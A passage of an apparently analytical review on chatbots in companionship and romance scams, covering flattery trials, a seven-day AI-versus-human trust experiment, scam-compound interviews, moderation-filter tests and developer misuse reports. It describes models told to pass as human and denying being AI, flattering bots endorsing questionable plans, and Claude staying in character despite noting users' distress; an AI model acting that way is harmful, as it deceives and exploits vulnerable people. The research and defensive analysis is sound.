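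In the main trial, 1,364 Americans used a flattering, neutral or challenging version of a chatbot, or no AI. Those with a chatbot had twelve conversations over three weeks. By the end, people with the flattering version felt almost as well understood by it as by the people in their lives, with a gap of 0.13 points on a seven-point scale, compared with 0.56 for the neutral version. They were also nearly as inclined to take personal problems to the chatbot as to friends and family.

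They were also less satisfied with their real social interactions, rating them 5.51 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. The difference is 0.20 standard deviations, which would put the average person in the flattered group at about the 42nd percentile of the neutral group. The researchers preregistered this measure only as exploratory, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

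Ibrahim and colleagues think the flattering chatbot made human company less satisfying by comparison. Their statistics are consistent with this explanation, but it is less certain than the effect itself because they did not randomly assign how understood people felt. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, they found no sign that one flattering conversation about a conflict made users blame the other person more. A chatbot may therefore make friends seem slightly less rewarding without criticizing them.

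People also seem to want flattery. When 500 people tried all three versions without labels, 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they did not rate its advice as more useful. Ibrahim and colleagues made their flattering chatbot with a closed model and a paragraph of instructions, and a group that wanted one would need only the same.

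### Whether a chatbot has cut anyone off

Of the six tasks, isolating people has the least support from these trials, because no randomized comparison found that a chatbot significantly reduced people's contact with others. Feeling less satisfied with friends is different from seeing less of them.

*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) is the smallest of these studies, but it offers the most direct comparison with not using a chatbot. Guingrich and Graziano assigned 183 people to either chat with Replika or play word games for at least ten minutes a day for three weeks. They measured social health with questions about belonging and satisfaction with other people.

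| Random comparison | People in the trial | Length | Result for social life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replika and word games | 183 | 3 weeks | No significant difference in social health |
| Flattering and neutral GPT-4o | 1,364 | 3 weeks | Almost no difference in time spent with others (−0.03 standard deviations) |
| Relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding Llama | 2,028 | 4 weeks | Social health 0.04 standard deviations higher, not significant |
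| Engaging voice and text in ChatGPT | 981 | 4 weeks | Slightly more socialising, not significant |

The Replika trial could easily have missed a modest effect. With about 90 people in each group, a simple comparison would reliably detect only differences of at least about 0.4 standard deviations, twice the drop in satisfaction that Ibrahim and colleagues found. The Llama trial was much more precise: its 95% confidence interval for the effect of a friendlier chatbot on social health ran from −0.02 to 0.10 standard deviations, which rules out all but a trivial loss. However, both groups in that comparison used a chatbot every weekday, so it would not reveal any harm common to the friendly and cold versions.

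The alternative explanation is that chatbots attract people who are already lonely. Guingrich and Graziano found that participants who most wanted company were more likely to see Replika as humanlike. Those who saw it that way also reported a greater impact on their relationships with family and friends, but the study measured only the size of that impact, not whether it was good or bad. In earlier surveys, people who sought out companion chatbots also gave loneliness and unmet social needs as their reasons.

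Loneliness therefore probably explains some of the link between heavy use and a poor social life, but nobody has measured how much. It does not explain everything, because Ibrahim and colleagues found that the effects of flattery were no stronger among people with weak social ties. A recruiter could use a chatbot that offers company to find people who are already lonely.

All these trials lasted weeks and involved short sessions with paid volunteers who knew they were talking to software. More importantly, none of the chatbots had instructions to turn people against their families. *Agentic Relationship Harm* (Tan, Igarashi and Echizen, 2026) tested whether a small open-weight Llama model, run on a local machine, would help a user manipulate or isolate another person. A filter designed for relationships blocked harmful help better than a general safety prompt did, but anyone who runs such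 a model can leave the filter out. The test measured the model's replies and had no human targets, so it cannot show whether the help would have worked.

The three-week flattery trial came somewhat closer to testing isolation on people. Its topics included questionable plans, such as ending a friendship or refusing to help someone, and the chatbot tended to approve of them. Participants still spent about as much time with other people as the neutral group did. But the chatbot kept no memory of earlier conversations and could not introduce participants to new people, whereas a high-control group can encourage someone to drop an old friend and immediately introduce her to new ones.

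## A chatbot in the role of romance scammer: the seven-day trial and the compound interviews

Participants in the companionship trials knew they were talking to software. A romance scammer's chatbot would have to pass as a person, keep someone's affection for weeks and then get them to do something. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) describes a short, harmless trial of this on volunteers, along with interviews with 145 people from inside the scam industry about the work such a chatbot would take over. The interviews are stronger evidence than the trial, which ended with only 22 participants.

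### Hook, line and sinker

Of the 145 insiders, 115 were low-level scammers, mostly survivors of human trafficking. The other 30 had more senior or specialised roles, such as team leader, money launderer or AI specialist. Gressel and colleagues found them between 2022 and 2025 through charities, survivor networks and their own contacts, and took notes instead of recording the interviews for safety reasons. They also spoke to five victims. The operations run from guarded compounds in Southeast Asia, where the researchers identified more than 500 suspected sites.

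Romance baiting has three stages, which the researchers call hook, line and sinker. In the hook stage, workers create social media and dating profiles with purchased identities and send messages in bulk, often pretending to have the wrong number. When someone answers, the worker finds out the person's job, city, family background, daily schedule and investment experience. The team then drops people who have little money, reply rarely or stay suspicious, and keeps those who seem lonely and eager for company.

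The line stage lasts weeks or months. The worker messages the victim every day, takes an interest in whatever the victim likes, and gradually lets slip that investing has gone well. One survivor played a successful woman in her thirties in the beauty industry. The survivor's managers chose that industry because most men would not ask for details and would not suspect a woman with her own money of being after their money.

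In the sinker stage, a senior specialist takes over the account and steers the victim to a fake trading website. One worker said a copy of such a site, with its source code, costs a little over $200. The victim sees large profits on the screen and can often withdraw a small sum, which makes the site look genuine. The scammers then press for bigger deposits, and when the victim tries to take the money out, they invent fees or freeze the account. Losses often reach tens or hundreds of thousands of dollars.

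One victim had long refused to invest and told the man it looked risky. He praised this caution and apologised for any discomfort. Then he suggested that the victim help manage his account instead, and began to describe the life they would have together.

### The 87% who only talk

In one division in Myanmar, roughly 260 of about 300 staff (87%) worked on the hook and line stages, finding and befriending victims by text. The remaining 40 or so ran the sinker stage, laundered the money, managed the others and looked after the technology. Gressel and colleagues worked this out from floor plans that trafficking victims had sketched and figures that the division's personnel staff confirmed.

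They also describe 87% of scam labour in general as ready for automation, which is a broad conclusion to draw from a single division. The basic structure does seem to be common, since 127 of the 145 insiders described systematic handovers from junior to senior staff. But the exact share probably varies, and it counts workers rather than what they contribute, even though the small group at the top brings in the money.

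The junior work is already close to mechanical. Workers copy and paste from scripts, follow playbooks for answering objections, and must meet quotas. Managers train them to give the victim "emotional value", and one worker's course included a personality test. A chatbot in this job would therefore be competing with a tired and frightened person reading from a script, often in a foreign language.

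### ChatGPT in the compounds

From late 2024, the researchers also asked interviewees about AI. All 34 insiders they interviewed in this period said that people in their operation used ChatGPT every day, and 30 mentioned using a VPN, which hides a computer's location, to reach it. The 34 are not a random sample, and some may have worked for the same companies, but their unanimity leaves little doubt that the practice was widespread.

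Workers mostly used ChatGPT to translate messages, improve their tone and draft replies from the chat history. One said they spoke no English and preferred ChatGPT to Google Translate because it could write in different emotional tones. Workers also routinely used face-swapping software for short video calls. Some operations had begun to automate more, for example by generating varied opening messages or having one worker use AI to answer several victims at once. None of the insiders knew of an operation that had fully automated the line stage.

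The workers used ChatGPT, which runs on closed models, without modifying it. At most, they shared a collection of prompts that had worked well before. The best-documented criminal use of chatbots to befriend people therefore involved neither open-weight models nor fine-tuning. The operations also depended on a company that can ban their accounts.

Managers told workers to avoid Chinese models because they feared surveillance by the Chinese government. That fear is sensible for a chatbot that runs on a Chinese company's servers, but a model downloaded to a private computer can run without sending anything to its developer. If the compounds apply the rule to downloaded models too, they rule out many of the best open-weight ones.

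The insiders said the main obstacle to full automation was cost, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying an AI developer for every message. That comparison dates from 2024 and 2025 and concerns closed models. *Cheap Date?* (Francis, Bright and Gallacher, 2026) estimates that mid-sized open models would cut the cost of a romance scam by more than 90%.

Gressel and colleagues regard full automation of the conversations as inevitable, because operations will copy competitors who profit from it and police raids make buildings full of captive workers a liability. They expect people to keep control of the sinker stage, which insiders considered too important to delegate. The pressures to automate are real, but an operation that already has hundreds of captive workers might prefer to use AI to help each worker scam more victims, which is how the insiders described its use.

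### Seven days on WhatsApp

For the trial, the researchers recruited 36 volunteers from a university community and its networks. Four took part in a pilot, 32 started the main study and 22 finished it. They came from 12 countries and believed they were helping with research on how people form relationships online. For a week, each exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. One partner was a university employee with six hours of training in scammers' methods, and the other was an AI.

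The AI partner combined two closed models, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's GPT-4o, with software that managed its memory and made its texting resemble a person's. The researchers did not fine-tune either model. Both partners followed a seven-day plan, based on real scammers' playbooks, that moved from small talk to more personal subjects. To win sympathy, the AI claimed to be ill on the fourth day. The conversations stayed platonic, and staff checked them twice a day for signs of distress.

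On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app, which stood in for the fake investment platform a scammer would ask a victim to install. Participants then rated both partners on five-point trust scales before learning that one of them was an AI.

| Measure | Example of what it covers | AI's advantage (standard deviations) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional trust | Being able to confide in the partner | 0.70 | 0.004 |
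| Connection | Feeling less lonely after talking | 0.54 | 0.020 |
| Reliability | Expecting the partner to keep a promise | 0.40 | 0.076 |
| Online trust | Being comfortable sharing personal details | 0.39 | 0.085 |
| Overall | Average of the scales | 0.64 | 0.007 |

The advantage here is the average difference between each participant's two ratings, divided by the standard deviation of those differences. Gressel and colleagues label the figures *r*, but with 22 people the p-values fit this measure rather than a correlation. For overall trust, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 1.1 standard deviations, so the AI's advantage could be slight, very large, or somewhere in between.

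Running five tests also raises the odds that at least one will produce a low p-value by chance. A simple correction divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by five, giving 0.01. Emotional trust and the overall score still pass, but connection does not. The evidence is therefore strongest that people found the AI easier to confide in. Several participants called it a good listener, and one described its company as "almost addictive". The evidence is weaker that they thought it more dependable, and dependability might matter more to somebody deciding whether to hand over money.

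### Ten installations against four

Gressel and colleagues report that 46% of participants installed the app the AI recommended, and 18% the one the human recommended. They give only percentages, but the closest whole numbers out of 22 are 10 and 4. With so few people, the true rates could be quite different. The Wilson interval, a standard way to express this uncertainty for small samples, is

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

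where *p* is the observed share, *n* is the number of people and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. This gives about 27% to 65% for the AI and 7% to 39% for the human partner.

Because the same 22 people met both partners, the overlap between the two intervals does not settle whether the AI did better. People who installed both apps or neither affect the two totals equally, so only those who installed exactly one show which partner had more influence. If the partners were equally persuasive, each of these people would be equally likely to have installed either app. McNemar's test calculates how likely a split at least as uneven as the actual one would be under that assumption.

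To run the test, we would need to know how many people installed both apps. Given totals of 10 and 4, that number could be anywhere from 0 to 4.

| Installed both | Only the AI's app | Only the human's app | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 0 | 0.03 |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 8 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 9 | 3 | 0.15 |
| 0 | 10 | 4 | 0.18 |

The difference is significant at the usual 5% level only if everyone who complied with the human also complied with the AI. This is possible, since some people are more compliant than others. But Gressel and colleagues call the AI's compliance rate significantly higher without reporting a test or how many people complied with both, so readers cannot check. A difference of 27 percentage points would be important if a larger trial confirmed it.

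### What else could explain the difference

The human partner recommended a puzzle app, while the AI recommended a productivity app that it claimed to have helped a friend improve. A participant might install the productivity app as a favour, or because it looked more useful, even if she trusted both partners equally. Having each partner recommend each app to half the participants would have removed this problem.

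The human partners were university employees doing the task as part of their job, and Gressel and colleagues concede that real scammers have months of practice and a desperate motive to succeed. A professional might have matched or beaten the AI. But a professional in a compound handles dozens of conversations and has less time for each, so it's hard to say which way using university employees biases the comparison.

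The amount of conversation probably explains much of the AI's advantage. Participants typically sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the AI rather than the human. They may have written more to the AI because they liked it more, or liked it more because it gave them more conversation. Speed and volume also seem to explain AI's lead over the debaters in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. The reason for the advantage would not matter to a scam operation, which would want a partner that doesn't tire.

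Participants were required to chat every day, which helped both partners. Most people ignore texts from strangers, so the trial cannot show whether an AI could start a conversation. Participants also knew they were in a university-backed study, which makes installing an unfamiliar app feel safer. The app was also free, so willingness to try it is a poor guide to willingness to invest $80,000.

Ten of the 32 people who started the main study dropped out, which the researchers attributed to lack of time or interest rather than harm. If we count all ten as refusing both requests, the compliance rates fall to 31% and 13%. Everyone was assigned both partners, so the dropouts are less likely to have distorted the comparison between them, unless people who disliked the AI were especially likely to leave. But a scammer who lost nearly a third of his targets in a week, even though they had agreed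 to talk to him daily and would be paid for finishing, would need to get much better at holding people's interest during the line stage.

### Passing as a person

Some participants briefly suspected they were talking to an AI, usually because it knew so much, but nearly all decided it was human. One asked her chat partner whether he was using AI to write his answers. The AI replied that it was typing in between work projects, and she believed it. The AI also forgot a participant's name and once introduced itself again, but participants put this down to forgetfulness.

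After the researchers revealed that one partner had been an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one. If they had all been guessing, the chance of at least 20 being right would have been less than 1 in 10,000. Gressel and colleagues attribute the result to hindsight bias, the tendency to feel that something was obvious once you know it. But that bias doesn't explain how participants picked the right partner. More likely, they had noticed differences between their partners without considering that one might be a machine. If so, a timely warning might help some victims, although real victims don't have a human partner to compare with the chatbot.

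Asking the chatbot whether it is an AI offers no protection. The researchers put five questions, such as whether it was a bot, 20 times each to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all given the trial's instructions to pass as human. None of the 300 answers disclosed that the chatbot was an AI. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and later ones may behave differently, but a scammer can choose whichever model is most likely to hide that it is an AI.

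### Why friendly talk gets past the filters

Developers also offer filters that screen messages for harmful content. Gressel and colleagues tested three: Meta's Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's Moderation tool and Google's Perspective. They had GPT-4.1 write 250 week-long conversations covering the hook and line stages, because they had ethical objections to sending real victims' chats to outside companies. Experts on romance baiting reviewed 40% of these conversations. The researchers also generated three other kinds of conversation, 250 of each. The table shows the share of conversations in which a filter flagged at least one message.

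| Type of conversation | Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI Moderation | Google Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scam | 97.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Online shopping scam | 75.6% | 0% | 0% |
| Romance baiting | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chat | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |

The filters flagged some romance-baiting conversations, but Gressel and colleagues reviewed the flagged messages, judged every one a false alarm, and put the detection rate at zero. OpenAI's tool, for example, classified a teasing remark about the other person's awkwardness as harassment. Even a filter that wrongly flags only about one message in 1,350 will flag 19% of conversations that are 280 messages long.

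OpenAI's and Google's tools screen mainly for abuse and other harmful speech, so their failure to catch any kind of fraud is unsurprising. Llama Guard 3's result is more informative because it caught nearly all of the tax scams. A tax scammer threatens the victim and demands payment, so a single message can reveal the scam. But a romance baiter might ask whether the victim has had lunch, which is objectionable only because of the purpose behind it, and the request for money may not come for another month, from a different person.

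A filter that reads the whole conversation has more evidence to use. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (Adnan, Manjunath and Khare, 2026) describes a program that keeps a running summary and looks for changes such as a new identity claim or a request for secrecy. The program recognised all 83 conversations in a collection of real romance frauds. According to *Making Sense of Scams* (2026), these conversations average 638 messages and eventually include a request for money. The conversations in Gressel and colleagues' test stop before any such request, so they are harder to recognise.

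To save the victim's money, a scam must be detected before the scammer asks for it. *PreScam* (Sun, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested language models on this using 11,573 conversations reconstructed from reports to an American consumer organisation. At each turn, the models estimated whether the scammer was about to make his final move. They picked up some warning signs but struggled to follow how the risk grew, and did much worse than classifiers trained specifically for the task.

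False alarms would also limit an early warning system. If one conversation in a thousand were a scam, and a detector caught every scam but wrongly flagged 2% of innocent conversations, about 20 of every 21 alarms would be false. Many of the false alarms would flag people who were falling in love.

Guardrails are more useful when a swindler openly asks for help with a crime. In *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios*, Mai, Gausen and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models about romance scams, identity theft and the impersonation of executives. Overall, 5.6% of the answers contained material that a criminal could use immediately, compared with 22.5% for two open-weight models fine-tuned to remove their guardrails. Such models may therefore help a beginner plan a fraud, but a worker who only wants a warm reply in good Spanish doesn't need them, because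 guardrails don't block that request.

### Control over victims and over workers

Romance baiting has traces of the isolation, monitoring, intimidation and rule-setting that make up coercive control. Early on, workers move the victim to an encrypted messaging app, supposedly for privacy. One worker described leading people from WeChat to QQ, another Chinese service, and then to an encrypted app. He or she also persuaded them to delete their dating apps to prove they were serious, which cut them off from other possible partners. Moving the conversation also takes it away from the company best placed to notice the fraud, so even a filter that could follow a whole conversation would receive only its opening.

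The playbook also tells workers to learn the victim's routine, write when the victim is most vulnerable, and phrase affection as instructions, such as "Be good and go to bed obediently!" Following small orders may accustom the victim to following larger ones. Intimidation comes mostly at the end, through frozen accounts and urgent deadlines. By then, leaving is also harder because the victim would have to give up both the imagined partner and the fortune shown on the screen.

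All of this is much weaker than the control a high-control group has over its members. The victim still lives at home, goes to work and can show the messages to a relative. Gressel and colleagues' trial did not test isolation. Participants had to keep the study confidential until it ended, but nobody asked them to keep their new friend a secret from their families.

The workers' situation is much closer to a high-control group at its worst. Many arrived through trafficking or false job offers. Team leaders watch them and report the disobedient to a punishment team, and managers threaten violence against those who miss their quotas. The companies keep workers in debt through inflated charges, including, in one case, a fee for breathing the sea air. Workers who do well can become supervisors and come and go freely. Leaving can require a ransom, so Zablocki's proposal to measure exit costs in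 dollars is easy to apply here. One family paid $40,000 to get a relative out of Myanmar.

This control depends on walls, guards and debts, and the interviews contain no evidence that chatbots play any part in it. Automation could eventually reduce the demand for captive workers, though Gressel and colleagues warn that it will not immediately free the thousands still in the compounds. Automation would also leave police with no buildings to raid and no survivors to describe what happened inside.

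## The AI tools that scam operations use

The scam-compound insiders whom Gressel and colleagues interviewed mostly typed into ChatGPT by hand. Other operations use software built around language models, which four investigations describe. A non-profit and a news agency carried out one of these, and AI developers carried out the other three. Across the four, nearly all the models known to have written to victims, or to have drafted messages for workers to send them, were closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. None of the investigations describes a fine-tuned model, and the only open-weight models they name are options in a program for monitoring staff. However, the evidence is skewed towards closed models because most of it comes from their developers.

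### Software sold to the compounds

In *Deceptive by Design*, a report for C4ADS, Di Girolamo (2026) examined two sets of tools that scammers in Myanmar and the Philippines said they used. C4ADS, a security non-profit in Washington that worked with the Associated Press, downloaded some of the programs and read their code to find out which models they called. The code is better evidence than a worker's impression because someone typing into a chat window usually cannot tell whose model is generating the replies.

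One of the tools, KT Smart Translation, lets a worker sign in to accounts on 14 social media platforms and chat in more than 100 languages. It translates the chats with ChatGPT and three other services. It keeps the chat logs, which a Chinese-speaking supervisor can have translated at any time.

KT also has four chatbots, including Google's Gemini and a web search assistant that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4. The one most relevant to befriending is a roleplay bot, also based on GPT-4. The worker gives it information about a profession, which it stores and uses to suggest replies in character. This is the simplest kind of customisation, since it uses only instructions and notes.

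Scammers who claim a false profession need help to keep up the pretence. Insurance Journal's *ChatGPT Was Used ‘to Help Scammers Do Their Thing’* (2025) quotes a former compound worker, Okindo, who posed as a Texas cattle rancher or an Alabama soybean producer to defraud American estate agents. When they asked him about cryptocurrency or local housing markets, he copied their questions into ChatGPT.

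The other set of tools, the 007TG suite, had 13 products. One of them, SCRM Champion, combined 15 platforms, mostly social media, on one screen, wrote automatic replies and suggested follow-ups. Its developers also wanted it to show whether a colleague had already contacted a target, and they advertised automatic transfers of targets between workers. The program used OpenAI's models, partly through Dify, a platform for combining models. C4ADS couldn't determine which versions it used, or whether it also used other companies' models, because the code was encrypted.

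Some of this software was aimed at the workers. CloudSeven, another 007TG product, recorded their hours, took random screenshots of their desktops and gave their managers AI-generated reports on their behaviour. SCRM Champion tracked the emotional tone of targets' replies, which Di Girolamo thinks could help managers judge whether a worker was deceiving people successfully. Ordinary employers also buy monitoring software, but in a guarded compound it becomes part of coercive control. In these cases, AI more clearly helped to control the workers than the victims.

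The Associated Press investigation *US tech powers global scam industry* (2026), made with the American television series Frontline, follows Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, an Indian man whom traffickers took to a compound in Myanmar. He posed as a 28-year-old Singaporean woman called Ella and had four days to make each victim fall in love, while supervisors with electric batons walked between the desks. The AI Incident Database lists KT among the systems allegedly involved in his case.

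Records Koorimannil smuggled out show that he targeted about 50,000 people in at least 17 countries in a month. He chatted with more than 100 people on a typical shift. Even if 100 of them were new each time, he would have chatted with only 3,000 people over thirty shifts, so most of the 50,000 probably received little more than an opening message. The software seems to have helped him mainly by extending his reach. As a Malayalam speaker, he could write to a sheep farmer in Kyrgyzstan and a pastry chef in Turkey on the same day.

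TRM Labs, a firm that traces cryptocurrency payments, found that scammers who had bought these tools took in tens of millions of dollars. Nobody knows how much they would have made without the tools. The tools also have legitimate uses, according to Associated Press' *Takeaways from AP/'FRONTLINE' investigation into how US tech is abused*, and Alibaba Cloud listed both SCRM Champion and CloudSeven on its marketplace.

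007TG announced in December 2025 that it was closing, and said hackers had damaged its systems. The true reason is unclear, because a Telegram marketplace popular with scammers stopped trading around the same time. C4ADS could not find out who owns KT. After the Associated Press shared its findings, OpenAI banned three accounts that had been supporting scams.

### A dating agency with an automated receptionist

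OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating agency called Klub Romantis, which very likely operated from Cambodia. The operation bought social media advertisements aimed at Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The advertisements led to a chatbot instructed to act as a flirtatious receptionist. It asked each man what sort of woman and relationship he wanted, then sent him to Telegram.

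On Telegram, the receptionist became a mixture of automated messages and human workers using ChatGPT. After winning the man's trust, it directed him to a fake dating platform and handed him over to a human "mentor". The mentor used ChatGPT to write and translate messages that pressed him to complete a series of "tasks", each requiring a larger payment. The scammers called the final payment the "kill", and ChatGPT helped produce daily reports listing the amount they hoped to get from each man. One letter demanded 20.5 million rupiah, or about $1,200. (OpenAI's report gives $12,000, apparently by mistake.)

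Scammers therefore used the chatbot mostly at the start, to sort men who had already clicked on an advertisement and begin befriending them. People took over when large sums were involved, as they do in romance baiting. This division of labour may last for some time. An interviewee in Bloomberg's *AI helps scam centres evade crackdown in Asia, dupe more victims* (2026) expects scam centres to need fewer "worker bees" but still need recruiters, coordinators, engineers and people to handle the money.

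OpenAI estimates that the operation was probably defrauding hundreds of victims a month. The scammers' messages suggest they took in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this. Criminals may exaggerate to impress their bosses, but they had little reason to lie to ChatGPT, and one user gave their occupation as "scammer" when asking it for tax advice.

OpenAI banned the ChatGPT accounts and a customer that had connected OpenAI's models to the operation's own software. It does not say which versions of the models the scammers used or mention any fine-tuning. OpenAI thinks the targeted advertisements were a major reason people engaged, so a group with a better chatbot but no way of reaching people would presumably have done worse.

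### The Poipet network

The second Cambodian operation, in or around the border city of Poipet, relied more on manual work. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), the investigation began with a lead from WhatsApp. The network ran investment, romance and gambling scams, and its members also posed as police officers demanding fines. They used ChatGPT to create false identities, write and translate messages, and make images of forged passports and legal notices. OpenAI doesn't describe any chatbot that talked to targets by itself, so human workers seem to have talked to them and collected the money.

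Some of the messages told targets to keep the conversations secret. In a separate scam that offered to recover earlier victims' losses, workers used ChatGPT to draft fake confidentiality agreements meant to discourage people from seeking outside help. Both tactics try to isolate people through text alone, the task for which the companionship trials provided the least evidence. OpenAI does not report how many people obeyed.

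Users in the Poipet network also used ChatGPT for office work involving what may have been forced labour. They advertised "chatter" jobs with free flights, meals and accommodation, and kept records of workers' debts, fines and salary deductions. Some conversations referred to apparent detention and escape attempts. These tasks don't require a model with weakened guardrails, because a table of salary deductions looks much the same in a lawful business.

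The operation may have interacted with hundreds of targets, some of whom lost thousands of dollars, although these figures again come from the scammers' own messages. OpenAI banned the accounts and passed information to other companies and the authorities.

This kind of routine use seems typical. Jack Stubbs, OpenAI's lead scams investigator, says in Fox News' *OpenAI fights back as scammers use tech to grab cash and data* that scammers most commonly misuse the company's models for basic translation. He calls the change "an evolution rather than a revolution". That description fits Poipet better than it fits a network of dating apps where most of the apparent users were software.

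### Dating apps with 4,700 artificial personas

A smaller precursor to the dating apps was a Telegram bot that offered romance scammers several AI models and advertised Anthropic's Claude as its "high EQ model" (Anthropic, 2025). Anthropic learned of the bot, which had more than 10,000 monthly users, from an independent researcher. Most users were scammers who wanted help with their messages, whereas Claude conducted the conversations itself in the dating apps.

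A studio in China used Claude to build more than 20 apps, which it advertised as fully human, and to play most of the people on them, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Over two weeks in April 2026, Claude ran more than 4,700 personas, which sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people. That is at most 94 messages per person on average, or about seven a day. To match this output, the studio would have needed about 234 human workers, each sending one message a minute for twelve hours a day.

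Claude's system prompt instructed it never to disclose that it was automated, to deflect requests for photos or video calls, and to take each relationship through a fixed series of stages. Users had a limited number of messages and matches, and paid for more with coins they bought in the app. The studio made money by keeping people chatting, whereas a romance baiter needs them to hand over their savings. Its business was closer to that of the companion apps that send messages pleading with users not to leave, except that the studio's users believed they were writing to people.

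About a quarter of the profiles belonged to real people, gig workers whom the studio paid for each message, video call and social media follow. The calls and follows helped persuade doubtful users that the apps were genuine. For messages, a small model from another developer suggested three replies, and the worker tapped one to send it.

Claude stayed in character in nearly all the exchanges that Anthropic sampled. The system prompt looked like one for an ordinary roleplay or companion app, and no single exchange revealed the deception or the payment scheme. Safety filters missed romance baiting in Gressel and colleagues' test for a similar reason. In a few exchanges, however, users disclosed serious illness or acute distress, and Claude identified the harm in its internal reasoning but still stayed in character.

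Anthropic banned the studio's accounts, most of which had links to Chinese resellers that rotate access to AI models. It also shared information with Apple, Google and other AI developers. *Anthropic披露AI相亲骗局* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, notes that Anthropic did not publish the users' ages, their financial losses or the studio's name. The case is strong evidence that a closed model can keep thousands of people in conversation while posing as human, but it does not show how much damage the operation did.

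### Where open-weight models appear

The table compares the models that talked to targets or helped workers do so.

| Operation | Models | Customisation | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| KT Smart Translation | GPT-4, Gemini and translation services | Instructions and stored notes | Program code and workers' accounts |
| SCRM Champion (007TG) | OpenAI models, possibly others | Software for combining models | Published technical details and archived pages |
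| Klub Romantis | OpenAI models | Instructions to play a receptionist | OpenAI's records |
| Poipet network | ChatGPT | None described | OpenAI's records, after a lead from WhatsApp |
| Dating apps | Claude and a small unnamed model | System prompt | Anthropic's records |

Open-weight models appear most clearly in CloudSeven, the program for monitoring workers. Its code lists more than 20 models and suppliers, including Llama, Gemma, Mistral and Qwen, which all have versions that anyone can download. But CloudSeven accessed these models through other companies' services instead of running them on its own machines, so those companies could still close the account.

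The list also shows only which models a customer could choose. C4ADS could read only part of CloudSeven's code and could not determine which models, if any, the monitoring component used. Di Girolamo notes that with so many options, a user who loses access to one model could easily switch to another. Open-weight models in such a tool would be useful mainly as backups.

The unnamed model in the dating apps might also be open-weight, since many small models are. But Anthropic says it informed "the relevant providers", which suggests that the studio was using companies' services. It is even less clear what kind of model other products use. HUMAN Security's *Satori Threat Intelligence Report* examines kits for controlling large numbers of phones, some with an AI layer that manages scam conversations. That layer could use an open-weight or a proprietary model.

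These operations had little reason to remove a model's guardrails, which rarely blocked their work. Bans were a bigger problem, but the operations could open new accounts or buy access from a reseller. Anthropic describes how a platform for virologists, unrelated to fraud, regained access to Claude within days of a ban. Its operator then used more permissive models for requests that Claude would refuse. A scam operation that met more refusals could do the same, and would need its own hardware only if no convenient service would accept it as a customer. Cost could also be a reason to switch, as simulated scams with open-weight models suggest.

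### What developers cannot see

Three of the four investigations relied heavily on AI developers' records, which mainly cover the developers' own models. If a compound ran Llama on its own computer, OpenAI would probably never know unless someone there also used ChatGPT.

Something like this has happened outside the scam industry. Anthropic found that a consultant, probably working with Mali's state intelligence service, had used Claude to build a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system ran entirely on local models, so banning the consultant's account did not stop it. Anthropic knew about the system only because the consultant had used Claude to build it.

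OpenAI learned of another case when a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to edit status reports on covert influence operations. The reports mentioned locally deployed models, especially Chinese ones. We can't tell from either case how common private models are among scammers, who may have less money and expertise than a government. But both cases came to light because someone with a local model also used a closed one, and developers couldn't detect an operation this way if it avoided closed models altogether.

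Developers may also see only part of an operation they detect. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the people OpenAI bans increasingly use several models. OpenAI also estimates that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers use it to commit them, but it can count only the scammers it recognises.

The bias cannot explain the whole pattern, because evidence from outside the developers also points to closed models. C4ADS found them in program code, and Okindo called ChatGPT the AI tool that scammers used most. The Associated Press, working from tens of thousands of leaked files and interviews with about three dozen current and former scammers, also found mainly ChatGPT and Gemini. These sources make it fairly certain that scam operations widely use closed models. They tell us less about how many operations also run a private model, because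 C4ADS studied products on public sale and an in-house model might never be sold.

There seems to be no public seizure, indictment or leak showing that a scam operation ran a language model on its own machines. Two law enforcement operations had the opportunity to find one, but neither is known to have done so. *Police Seize 100+ Servers After Four-Year Investment Fraud Investigation* (Muncaster, 2026) reports on a German-led action against a €4 million scheme. *Scam Center Strike Force Conducts Seizures of Chinese-Run Illicit Scammer Marketplace* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2026) covers an operation against Xinbi Guarantee, in which officials also froze $52 million in cryptocurrency.

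That absence is only weak evidence, because investigators have little reason to look. A fraud case depends on the victims, the money and the suspects' identities, and a prosecutor gains little by proving which model wrote the messages. A technician searching a laptop for bank details and victims' names could also overlook a 4 GB model file.

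## What an automated romance scam costs with open-weight models

Scam operations have mostly used closed models, but they might switch to open-weight ones that did the same work for much less. *Cheap Date?*, which Francis, Bright and Gallacher posted on 3 December 2026, estimates the cost by having AI agents run romance scams on imitation websites. An agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by opening a page or sending an email. According to the paper's abstract, mid-sized open-weight models can run such a scam for less than a tenth of the cost of human labour. This is useful evidence about cost, although the targets were also artificial.

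### Nineteen models on three imitation websites

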